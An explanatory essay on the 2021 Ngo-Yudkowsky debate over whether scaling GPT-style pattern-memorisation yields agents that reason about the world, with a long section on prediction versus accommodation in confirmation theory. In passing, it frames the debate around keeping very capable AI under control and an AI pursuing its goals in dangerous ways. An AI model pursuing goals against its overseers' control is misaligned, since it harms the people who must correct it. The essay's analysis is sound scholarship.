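# Does the success of deep learning show that scaling up pattern-memorisation produces agents that reason about the world?

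## What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2021

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers train large neural networks on data instead of writing the rules of a task by hand. Most of the best-known AI systems of the past decade, from Go-playing programs to chatbots, use it. People have long disagreed about whether trained networks do little more than store and recombine an enormous number of patterns from their training data, or whether they learn some ability to reason about the world that carries over to situations the data never contained.

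In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in writing, as part of a debate about how hard it would be to keep very capable AI under control. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and by early 2022 he worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Ngo hoped that AI systems would do useful scientific work, including work on how to control AI, well before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to do such work would already be close to dangerous. Much therefore depended on whether progress from the language models of the day to a system that could do science would be gradual.

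### Neural networks and GPT-3

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent a text or a board position, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Gradient descent improves the parameters. For each one, a computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error. It then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process a huge number of times.

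"Algorithm" can mean two things in this process. Researchers design the training algorithm, which consists of gradient descent and the network's layout, or architecture. The learned algorithm is the computation that the trained parameters carry out. Nobody writes the learned algorithm, and it is hard to work out from billions of parameters.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look at the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Researchers care most about the loss on text kept out of training, because a large network could do well on its training text by memorising it. Training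 a network to predict the text in a very large general collection is called pretraining.

The language model that Ngo and Yudkowsky had to consider in 2021 was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and that seven smaller versions were trained for comparison, the smallest with 125 million. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens and had the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, except for its attention patterns, which govern how the calculation for one token draws on earlier ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so the two models differed mostly in size.

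People were struck that GPT-3 could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. A user typed in worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model continued the text without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues found that it answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score beat the best specially trained systems that worked without reference material. They also devised tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as unscrambling words or using a made-up word after a single definition, and GPT-3 showed some skill at these. It did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at some reading comprehension tests.

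According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability to pick up a task from few or no examples. In *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), researchers found it remarkable that the ability came merely from a larger model and more data, and several of them expected the trend to continue. But Brown and colleagues left open, in a footnote, whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Ngo and Yudkowsky's dispute is largely about whether learning and recognising a task in this sense are really different.

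### Shallow and deep cognition

On the first day of the debate, 5 September, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He suspected that making such models larger, which he called "Stack More Layers", would not be enough to produce general intelligence.

He called a pattern shallow if it holds only over a narrow range of cases, and deep if it also works far from the cases that gave rise to it. A mind that runs on shallow patterns needs very many of them to handle a broad range of cases, while a mind with deep patterns needs fewer. He gave the example of driving, where what a system learns in order to drive red cars well will also work for blue cars, even if it has never driven one. His other example was humans, who prove theorems using the same mental abilities their ancestors needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another.

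When Ngo used the word "shallow" about an imagined future agent, Yudkowsky asked what he meant, then suggested testing for it by giving the system an example mildly outside its training data and watching it fail. Ngo roughly agreed, but Yudkowsky immediately struggled to find an illustration. He wanted to say that the next GPT might predict the product of 27 and 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had just shown that the two abilities were "awfully" close together. This is a small incident, but it shows that even Yudkowsky, who had drawn the distinction, could not reliably say in advance where shallow patterns would fail.

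He also treated depth as a matter of degree. In his view, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had thought more deeply than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In a later conversation, he said that science takes some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. He thought a large amount of shallow cognition might achieve a lot in some fields. For example, a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising masses of relatively shallow proof patterns from practice against itself and then searching very widely, without ever abstracting mathematics as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

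He was far more doubtful about sciences that deal with the physical world, where he thought deep cognition was needed. In these sciences, a system must form hypotheses about things it cannot see directly and devise experiments to tell them apart. It must also find new ways to represent a question in domains where simulating a billion training examples is impractical.

### Ngo's document of 25 September

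Ngo replied with a written statement of his position. He first noted that systems far less general than people had thought necessary had succeeded at chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and predicting the shapes of proteins. He then objected to the description of GPT-3 as a shallow pattern-memoriser, because he saw "a continuous spectrum" between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He gave a one-paragraph argument for this view.

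Ngo argued that to memorise more and more patterns beyond a certain point, a system has to understand them at a high level of abstraction and infer some parts of them from others. For example, a network could separately store the sums of all million pairs of numbers below a thousand, but a procedure for carrying digits covers them all and takes up much less room.

Ngo next argued that if the patterns come from the real world, the same process leads to "the gradual development of a world-model", meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use on questions that were not in its training data. This step matters because a compact description of a body of text might describe the things the text is about, or only how people write. Ngo assumed that the pressure to predict favours the first, and did not argue the point further in this passage.

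Ngo wrote that his position seemed more consistent with the success of deep learning so far than Yudkowsky's did. He added that his advocacy "loses points for being post-hoc", since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

Finally, Ngo predicted that deep learning would lead to agents that reason about the world in increasingly impressive ways, though he had no strong position on how far this would require new architectures and algorithms. The word "agents" matters because a system that only predicts text does not pursue anything. Later in the document, Ngo listed three kinds of training that he expected to contribute to general intelligence: prediction of text, code and video; reinforcement learning (training by reward) on limited tasks; and reinforcement learning to reach long-term goals in rich environments. So he did not suppose that a bigger GPT-3 would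 become a capable agent through pretraining alone.

Ngo explained the underlying view in a March 2022 interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, when Daniel Filan asked him whether something more like "real reasoning" would have to be added to pattern recognition. Ngo replied that real reasoning is definitely necessary, but he doubted that it is a different kind of thing. Much high-level human thought seemed to him to be pattern recognition, as when a physicist reaches for a metaphor or a mathematician pictures numbers as objects. He also cited with approval the idea that explicit reasoning is skill at matching a special sort of pattern that comes with a justification. This makes the continuity view easier to believe but harder to refute, because any reasoning a network displays can be classed as more advanced pattern recognition. The view has content only if it claims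 that there is no large gap between the simpler and more advanced forms.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and the view Ngo ascribed to him

Yudkowsky's margin comment on the sentence about memorising more patterns and needing abstraction and inference begins "Correct." He added that one can accept this and still doubt that GPT-like architectures can keep learning deeper patterns. Such a network captures more patterns than a person does, but he doubted that the overlap among them would ever reach the depth and generality that people get from fewer. As a precedent, he pointed to the architectures used before the transformer, the design that the GPT models share. They had handled shallower patterns and then run into trouble with deeper ones.

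Their disagreement was fairly narrow. Yudkowsky accepted the premise that pressure to memorise produces abstraction, but disputed how far a single architecture could take this process, a question on which Ngo had declined to take a strong position.

The idea of an abrupt change comes from Ngo. He expected Yudkowsky to say that a system which memorises patterns must go through "a sharp transition in its cognitive algorithms" before anyone can rely on its reasoning in unfamiliar fields, such as unsolved questions in science. He supposed that the main argument would be the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky did not comment on that sentence, so calling the idea "Yudkowsky's view" without qualification goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote.

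Yudkowsky's other remarks only partly support this reconstruction. In its favour, he told Ngo that systems often have threshold functions inside them as well as smooth ones, and that only ignorance makes one imagine the whole as a single smooth curve. But he also told Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who followed the debate, that his models at least permitted a period in which odd, "half-able" AI systems affected the world for some time. When he imagined a future system that wrote correct science papers, he suspected that shallow learning in it would have added up to something deep, which is close to Ngo's account. He would not say what GPT-like systems lacked, because he thought a correct public list of the missing capabilities would do the world no good. That reason may be sincere, but his silence means he made fewer definite claims than Ngo, so evidence can contradict less of his position.

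Others have since argued for a break. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator of the 2021 debate, predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work really well in domains far from those they were trained in. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats general intelligence as binary, so that a system either has it or lacks it.

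### Three claims that the debate runs together

There are three separable claims here. Ngo's continuity view is that pattern-memorisation gradually becomes general intelligence as a system has to capture more patterns. He ascribed the sharp-transition view to Yudkowsky. The scaling-suffices claim is that existing methods can reach general intelligence with more computation and data.

Ngo did not claim that scaling is enough, though he leaned some way towards that view in the 2022 interview with Filan. He observed that neural networks had improved for about seventy years with relatively few big algorithmic changes, but said he was very uncertain how much algorithmic progress further scaling would need. Tallinn gave the plainest statement of the claim in the debate when he tried to say how Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI to co-found the AI company Anthropic, would answer Yudkowsky.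 Tallinn's version of the answer was "pattern matching all the way up the ladder of abstraction". On that view, GPT-3 was underpowered but lacked nothing fundamental.

Yudkowsky's "Correct" reply addresses the claim that scaling is enough. In the conversation that followed the document, he said GPT-3 had not convinced him that one could extend the same architecture to 300 trillion parameters, train it on ten trillion samples and get human-equivalent performance. That would be about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had and, if a sample is a token, about 33 times as much text.

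Progress cannot be both gradual and abrupt over the same stretch of development, but scaling could be enough in either case. As a network is scaled up with a fixed method, it might improve smoothly, or its learned algorithm might suddenly change at some point. Progress could also be gradual and still depend on many inventions that each add a little. Showing that new inventions were necessary therefore does not show that progress was abrupt.

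| Claim | If it is true, one should see | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity view | Skill on unfamiliar problems rises bit by bit as systems capture more patterns, with many half-competent systems along the way | Prediction keeps improving for a long time while skill on unfamiliar problems stays flat, or such skill appears suddenly in many fields at once |
| Scaling-suffices claim | A fixed method keeps bringing gains as computation and data grow, up to human level and beyond | Gains run out until researchers change the method |
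| Sharp-transition view | Fluent systems go on failing just outside their training data, and then one of them becomes reliable across many new domains within a short span | Partial success on new problems grows steadily, with no break |

### Two meanings of an algorithmic break

The phrase "a sharp transition in its cognitive algorithms" is also ambiguous. It could mean that researchers have to invent a new training algorithm, as they did when the transformer replaced earlier designs, or that the learned algorithm changes abruptly inside a network while the training algorithm stays the same. Ngo's wording suggests he meant the learned algorithm, since he spoke of what the pattern-memoriser itself undergoes. Yudkowsky's comment about GPT-like architectures concerns the training algorithm, so the two men were to some extent answering different questions.

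Ngo came close to drawing the distinction himself in 2022, when he told Filan that the fundamental question was how much structure researchers must build into their algorithms and how much a system can learn. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out possible sequences of moves and estimate how well each will turn out. Engineers can build it in, and he saw no reason not to, since it is so useful. A network might also learn to do something like it internally, though Ngo thought that would be really hard. If engineers add the search, they change the training algorithm, and performance may jump that day, but the jump would not be evidence of how learning proceeds. A network that develops search during ordinary training changes its learned algorithm instead, and the speed of that change is directly relevant to Ngo's spectrum.

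A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which defends a sharp threshold, raised the same question, asking whether the step lay in the mind's architecture, its basic learning algorithms or the content those algorithms learn. The reply was that it lay in the architecture, with a comparison to Turing machines, abstract devices that can in principle carry out any computation. But engineers could design an "architecture" in this sense, or it could form during training, so the answer does not settle which kind of break is meant.

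A large gain from a new training method is evidence against the claim that scaling suffices, but it is weak evidence about whether progress is continuous unless the gain is both sudden and broad. An abrupt change inside a small network shows that learned algorithms can change suddenly, but not that general reasoning must arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky allowed that shallow patterns and a great deal of search might prove a hard theorem, so such a proof does not refute him unless the way the system found it looks deep. Fluent argument would not have persuaded him either. Ngo imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics, and Yudkowsky answered that it could do this without any ability to do science, much as a person with an excellent memory and a talent for paraphrase might.

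Even a clear failure can have more than one explanation. Ngo described an AI scientist that works well for hours or days but loses the thread when it runs for a month. On Yudkowsky's reading, such an agent would have memorised shallow patterns and met a situation slightly outside them. Ngo thought it might reason in general and powerful ways over short periods but lack long-term memory, a specific skill nobody had trained it to have. Training that skill would help distinguish the two explanations. If Ngo is right, a modest amount of training on long tasks should be enough for the agent to apply its other abilities to them, whereas if it had only memorised shallow patterns, each new kind of long task should need its own large training set.

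## How much a theory gains from fitting results already known

Ngo gave less weight to his own argument from the success of deep learning because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view until the GPT models appeared. He had therefore already seen much of the evidence for the continuity view when he adopted it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* contains his document and both men's comments, and Yudkowsky's reply to the passage ignores that Ngo had already given the argument less weight.

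It isn't obvious that Ngo needed to make a prediction in advance, since GPT-3's abilities are the same whether he changed his mind before or after seeing them. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions serve to "impress the ignorant vulgar". Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that there is still considerable disagreement about what successful predictions are worth.

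As *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines the modern terms, a hypothesis accommodates data that its author designed it to fit, and predicts data that it fits without having been designed to do so. A hypothesis can therefore "predict" something that everyone already knows. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain, but Einstein seemingly did not use this fact in constructing general relativity, so most philosophers count it as a prediction of his theory.

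### Likelihood ratios and old evidence

The case against any discount comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If GPT-3's abilities were twice as probable under the continuity view as under the sharp-transition view, observing them would double the odds of the continuity view relative to the other. The formula doesn't take into account whether the evidence was known before the hypothesis was proposed. The economist John Maynard Keynes concluded in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that Keynes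 thought prediction only looked special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a technical difficulty with using known results as evidence. Once people know a result, its probability for them is 1, and a result with probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Taken literally, this argument would mean that old evidence never supports a new theory. Yet scientists rely on old evidence all the time. Garber quotes Glymour's examples, which include Copernicus arguing from observations made over millennia and Newton arguing for gravitation from Kepler's laws.

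The usual solution is to ask what probability one would have assigned to the result without knowing it. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a LessWrong article, describes this as pretending that all the hypotheses were around from the very beginning. For Ngo's claim, one imagines someone in 2018 who has both views in writing but has never heard of GPT-3, and asks how strongly each view would lead them to expect it.

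This answers Glymour, but it is hard to do honestly. Nobody described the continuity view in 2018 in enough detail to derive a probability from it. Anyone who reconstructs it now knows what happened, and will be tempted to produce a version that predicts GPT-3. The formula doesn't take into account when a probability was assigned, but this affects how far we can trust it.

Some philosophers have gone much further than Ngo and held that a theory gets no support from facts its author used to build it. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson gives a counterexample in which someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the fraction of black tickets in the urn is roughly the fraction drawn. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes the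 same point with a class's average test score, which can only be calculated from the students' scores and is established beyond doubt by them.

So Ngo's view keeps some support from fitting results already known. But the urn is an easier case, because everyone agrees on how the drawing works and only one number is unknown, while the general picture behind the continuity view is still in dispute.

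### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show why fitting a known result can count for less. Suppose that in 2018 there were ten equally believable versions of the continuity view. In every version, memorising patterns led gradually to general intelligence, but the versions differed on what kind of training this takes and how soon the effects would show. Two of them implied that a network trained only to predict text would learn new tasks from a few examples. The other eight implied that it would not, perhaps because they required a body, training by reward, or far more computation.

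The family as a whole then gives the result a probability of 2/10, or 0.2. If the rival view gives it 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, and someone who started with even odds should end up about 67% confident in the continuity view.

Now suppose that, after GPT-3, a supporter states only a version that fits. That version gives the result a probability of 1, ten times what the rival gives it. The two versions that fit held only a fifth of the family's probability in 2018, so the starting odds on them against the rival were 0.2 to 1, and multiplying by 10 gives 2 to 1 again. The supporter would get 91% only by wrongly starting from even odds. Howson made a similar argument against treating prediction as special in itself. He argued that a general theory with one of its blanks filled in is more specific than the general theory, so it can't have been more probable to begin with.

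The size of the correction depends on how many versions would have got it right:

| Share of versions that expected the result | Likelihood ratio against a rival that gave it 0.1 | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 in 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

In the last row, GPT-3 counts against the continuity view, even though one version of the view fits it perfectly. So whether GPT-3 supported Ngo's view at all depends partly on how many people who believed in a smooth path to general intelligence in 2018 would have expected text prediction to be on that path, which is hard to find out now.

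### Which objections apply to Ngo

John Worrall's account comes closest to this calculation. He divides a theory into a core and the free parameters whose values the core leaves open. His standard example is the theory that light is a wave. Sodium light passing through two slits makes a pattern of bright and dark bands, and a physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. The theory with that wavelength filled in is bound to fit the bands, but the bands support that completed theory only if there is already some independent reason to think that light is a wave.

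Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light implied, with nothing left to adjust, that there would be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. Worrall contrasts this with the physicists who thought light was made of particles, and who suggested afterwards that suitable "diffracting forces" might account for the spot. He asks whether anyone needed the result to arrive at the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the experiment came first.

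The core of Ngo's view does fairly well by this test. He argued that a system which has to store more and more patterns will be pushed into abstraction, and someone could have made that argument in 2010, without GPT-3. The argument doesn't settle how far a network can get on text alone or how big it has to be, and GPT-3 helped to answer those questions. But its success can't add much support to the core claim, because if GPT-3 had failed to pick up tasks from examples, Ngo could have kept that claim and said that the network was too small or that text was the wrong data.

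Another worry is overfitting. Real measurements contain errors, and a curve with enough adjustable numbers will fit the errors as well as the trend, so it matches the old data closely but predicts new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers on all of it. If we can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, it doesn't matter which data each of them used. Otherwise, Penny's successful predictions are a sign that she didn't overfit.

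One score they use takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version gives to the data, then subtracts 1 for each adjustable number. Adding an adjustable number therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. The score estimates how accurate a statistical model's predictions will be, so applying it to a paragraph of English is only an analogy. Still, Ngo's view is short and simple, and if "how far text alone will go" counts as one adjustable number, the penalty is small.

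Peter Lipton worried that people fudge their theories to fit results they already know. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The strain is obvious in that example, but people are poor judges of strain in their own theories, so Lipton thought that if a theory was built to fit known evidence, that was some reason to suspect a fudge. Ngo had less motive to fudge than most, since he was giving up an earlier opinion rather than rescuing it. The weakness of his view is that it can stretch to fit almost any behaviour of a network without seeming strained.

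A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the discount seems natural. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses, and another recites the same 99 results after seeing them. Both then predict that the next toss will be heads. We believe the first person, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. On this reasoning, Ngo's earlier opinion lowers our trust in him as a forecaster, which matters to anyone who accepts the continuity view on his word but much less to someone who can examine the argument. Marc Lange pointed out that if the 99 tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, we believe both people about equally, because we can see the pattern ourselves.

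Fitting a theory to known results can have one advantage over predicting them. Dellsén argues that someone who has made a prediction has a motive to adjust the data to fit it, while someone who builds a theory on existing data does not. OpenAI may have had this motive, since it had staked a great deal of money on larger models before it reported how well GPT-3 did. Ngo had no part in GPT-3 and had not expected its results. This difference doesn't matter much here, because many outsiders tried the model for themselves.

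Of these reasons, the blanks that Worrall describes seem to justify most of the penalty. Reducing the likelihood ratio by a factor of two to five looks defensible, though no records exist that would settle the figure. Ngo's confession also bears on the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability that Yudkowsky's position gave to the GPT models. Ngo had held a position close to Yudkowsky's, and the models surprised him enough to change his mind, which is some evidence that this probability was low.

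### The argument about expected utility theory

Ngo and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this kind of evidence earlier in September, with the roles reversed. They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weights how much it wants each possible outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is, then picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky relied on the theory when he argued that very capable AI would pursue its goals in dangerous ways.

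In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, since evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. When Ngo insisted on predictions, Yudkowsky said that the theory makes plenty, but that people had already reached them through common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy orgasms. A sceptic will call that too obvious to count, although no other theory of the mind specifically implies it, and organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

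Ngo accepted that fitting past data is important evidence, but he thought people who see a theory match existing data elegantly greatly overestimate how much the data favour it. Making falsifiable predictions seemed to him "approximately the only reliable way to avoid it". He also expected a really deep theory to give insight in unexpected areas. Asked for an example from probability theory, he named the applications of the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many random quantities. Yudkowsky said that in that case he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as an example, though that seemed to him too easy a trick.

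Ngo said that any theory can "predict" what we already know. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if somebody derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly, and this seems to be their central disagreement. Yudkowsky is right about the logic, because theories differ in how well they predict the past. But an outsider who can't check a derivation needs some other sign that it is sound, and a successful forecast is the best one available. Yudkowsky also argued that we have to reason from known results, because there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said that people who refuse to reason from them will use some unstated theory instead.

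Ngo mostly held himself to his own standard. Without being asked, he gave the continuity view less credit. In a later conversation he said that Go resembles chess, so one should have expected shallow methods to work on it, and he added unprompted that Yudkowsky could call this post-hoc too. But in September 2021 the continuity view's record of successful forecasts was no better than expected utility theory's. Its main prediction, that deep learning would lead to agents that reason in increasingly impressive ways, had no date or threshold.

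Yudkowsky's record is more mixed. He said that without a detailed theory and successful forecasts he lowers his confidence, like someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks less boldly than they would with a map. Yet he put the chance of a "miracle" saving humanity from AI below 10%, which is not very tentative, though he attributed much of that low figure to people being unprepared to use a miracle. He also didn't extend his tolerance for retrospective evidence to his opponents.

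### Yudkowsky on GPT-3

In the conversation that followed the September document, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to GPT-3. Ngo asked how strongly its abilities counted against Yudkowsky's view compared with that of Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected AI progress to be fairly gradual. Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence" for Dario Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to be the person who had made something like an advance prediction about GPT-3.

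That is Ngo's standard. If fitting known results is enough to support expected utility theory, then how strongly GPT-3 supports a view should depend on how probable the view made GPT-3, no matter who pointed this out or when. One can partly reconcile the two positions. Yudkowsky thought expected utility theory so simple that anybody can see what it implies. The implications of "pattern matching all the way up" are less clear, so a forecast by someone who held that view helps to show what it implied. But this again leaves Yudkowsky to judge which theories are clear enough to be excused from making advance predictions.

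His remark is also slight evidence about the missing number from 2018. If Amodei was "the person" who foresaw GPT-3, then few of the people who believed in gradual progress did, and the lower rows of the table become more plausible. Ngo said he remembered Christiano being optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, but he didn't know how far the company's work on GPT-2 had got by then. If Christiano had already seen early results, he too would have been accommodating them rather than predicting them.

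Nor does Amodei's credit pass automatically to Ngo, since Amodei's view was close to the claim that scaling suffices, which Ngo did not make.

Later in the same conversation, Yudkowsky expanded on this, saying that GPT-3 was partly evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and partly evidence that its task needed shallower cognition than he had thought. He admits surprise in the first point, but the second protects his broader picture, because a machine's success at a shallow task by shallow means is little evidence about whether such means can do science.

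Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows in advance exactly how much thought each task requires. Machines will tend to succeed first at tasks whose difficulty people had overestimated, so the successes that surprise us will tend to be on tasks that were easier than they looked. This is a sound point about selection, but it makes the depth of a task one of Worrall's blanks, to be filled in from the outcome. Yudkowsky more or less conceded this when he asked how anyone in 2014 could have guessed that Go was shallower than driving a car.

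Suppose the rival view's illustrative probability of 0.1 also comes from ten versions. In one of them, text prediction and everything GPT-3 picked up from it need only shallow patterns. If Yudkowsky keeps only that version, it gives GPT-3 a probability of 1. If Ngo also keeps only a version that fits, the ratio is 1 to 1 and GPT-3 doesn't favour either view. Each side therefore has to count the versions it discarded when calculating its probability.

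The reading accommodates results already known, but that doesn't make it wrong, and there were ways to check it independently. Yudkowsky thought that many people at the tenth percentile of intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if someone paid them well enough, and would easily beat GPT-3 at it. A system that had grasped the method of multiplication should cope with longer numbers, so GPT-3's trouble with them was evidence of shallowness that didn't depend on how well it wrote. With that support, the explanation was reasonable for GPT-3. It becomes less credible each time someone reuses it, because a person who calls each task shallow only after a system succeeds at it is no longer predicting anything in particular. Yudkowsky did set some limits in advance, since he said that inventing nanotechnology by shallow thought would astonish him.

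Yudkowsky had been through something similar before. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he focused on AI that improves its own design, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without such self-improvement. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his arguments about self-improvement had not been false, but that something else had happened first. He added that he could plausibly be wrong about other things in similar ways. Ngo later objected that the arguments relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make them less relevant, and that they were incorrect once this premise was included. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that one should learn to state such premises out loud.

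### Results after September 2021

Ngo's wording has been fixed since 25 September 2021, so later results can't have influenced it, and the main reason for the discount doesn't apply to them. In the illustration, GPT-3 has already eliminated eight of the ten versions of the continuity view, and the 2 to 1 ratio already accounts for that. Suppose the surviving versions give some later result a probability of 0.9, and what remains of the rival view gives it 0.3. That result favours the continuity view by 3 to 1, with no discount, which brings the combined ratio to 6 to 1.

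However, the date of a result matters only if the two views lead to different expectations about it. Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to become more impressive, and even striking results may not separate his view from Ngo's. Ngo's one explicit advance prediction in the later conversation was that mathematics would be like Go and machines could do it shallowly, but Yudkowsky said he had the same sense, at least compared with science. He had also written in the margin of Ngo's document that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, so a machine proof of it would do little to favour Ngo's view over his. They differed more over whether AI could become better at scientific research than a person at the tenth percentile while still lacking general intelligence. Ngo expected this, and Yudkowsky suspected that such systems would stall at a lower level.

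Known results can also mislead when people select the ones that fit their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Among so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards would provide no evidence of a real connection. There are now hundreds of tests of AI systems, and supporters of either view can find several that suit it. Deciding what a test would show before looking at the scores, and counting the unfavourable results, reduces this risk.

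Mario Alai has also argued that a fact supports a theory more if it is unlike the facts used to build the theory. A later language model answering more trivia questions than GPT-3 is the same kind of evidence that Ngo had already taken into account. Evidence about what happens inside a network as it learns arithmetic, or how an agent copes with weeks of unfamiliar work, is less like what he started from and should count for more.

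Finally, the later evidence has to bear on what Ngo wrote. He listed reinforcement learning among the kinds of training he expected to matter, so an agent that owes its skill to reinforcement learning is consistent with his view, while someone who expected pretraining alone to be enough would have to amend theirs. But Ngo also declined to say how many new architectures and algorithms would be needed. His view is compatible with none or a dozen, so neither number would support it much.

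## The theoretical case that better prediction requires reasoning

Ngo mostly took it for granted that predicting text would push a network towards a model of the world. Others had already argued for this, most fully Gwern Branwen (2020) in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about GPT-3. Branwen concluded that a network that has learned the easy regularities of text would eventually reach a point where only real understanding could improve its predictions.

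### Measuring prediction in bits

The losses given so far are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Branwen used bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A network that gives the right character a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that character, and one that gives it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits.

The bits that measure a predictor's loss are the same bits that measure the size of a computer file. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program, which uses few bits for text the predictor expected and many for text it didn't. The size of the compressed file is within a couple of bits of the predictor's total loss, so training a network to predict text also trains it to compress text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI,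 still describes most of the methods in modern AI as harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

### From letter frequencies to other minds

Computers usually store an English character as one of 256 values, so guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A network soon learns that "e" is common, "z" is rare and a space appears about every five characters, which lowers the loss to about 5 bits. It then learns words, spelling and punctuation, bringing the loss to 3 or 4 bits, since the second half of a long word is usually easy to guess from the first. At this stage, its output is correctly spelled but still makes no sense.

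The network then has little left to gain within words, so the next improvements come from associations between them. For example, "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely, and nautical words appear together in sea stories. Learning these associations brings the loss just below 3 bits. To reduce it further, the network has to use word order, for instance to work out which president followed which in a sentence containing "after". Its sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. Programs that only count short sequences of words begin to fall behind here because they can't, for example, close a bracket that opened much earlier.

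A network's output sounds human for a few sentences when its prediction error is somewhere between 1 and 2 bits. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits and argued that the remaining difference lies in how well the network handles facts, causes and other minds. Its error rises slightly whenever it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt, treats a dead character as alive, or fails to track what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another.

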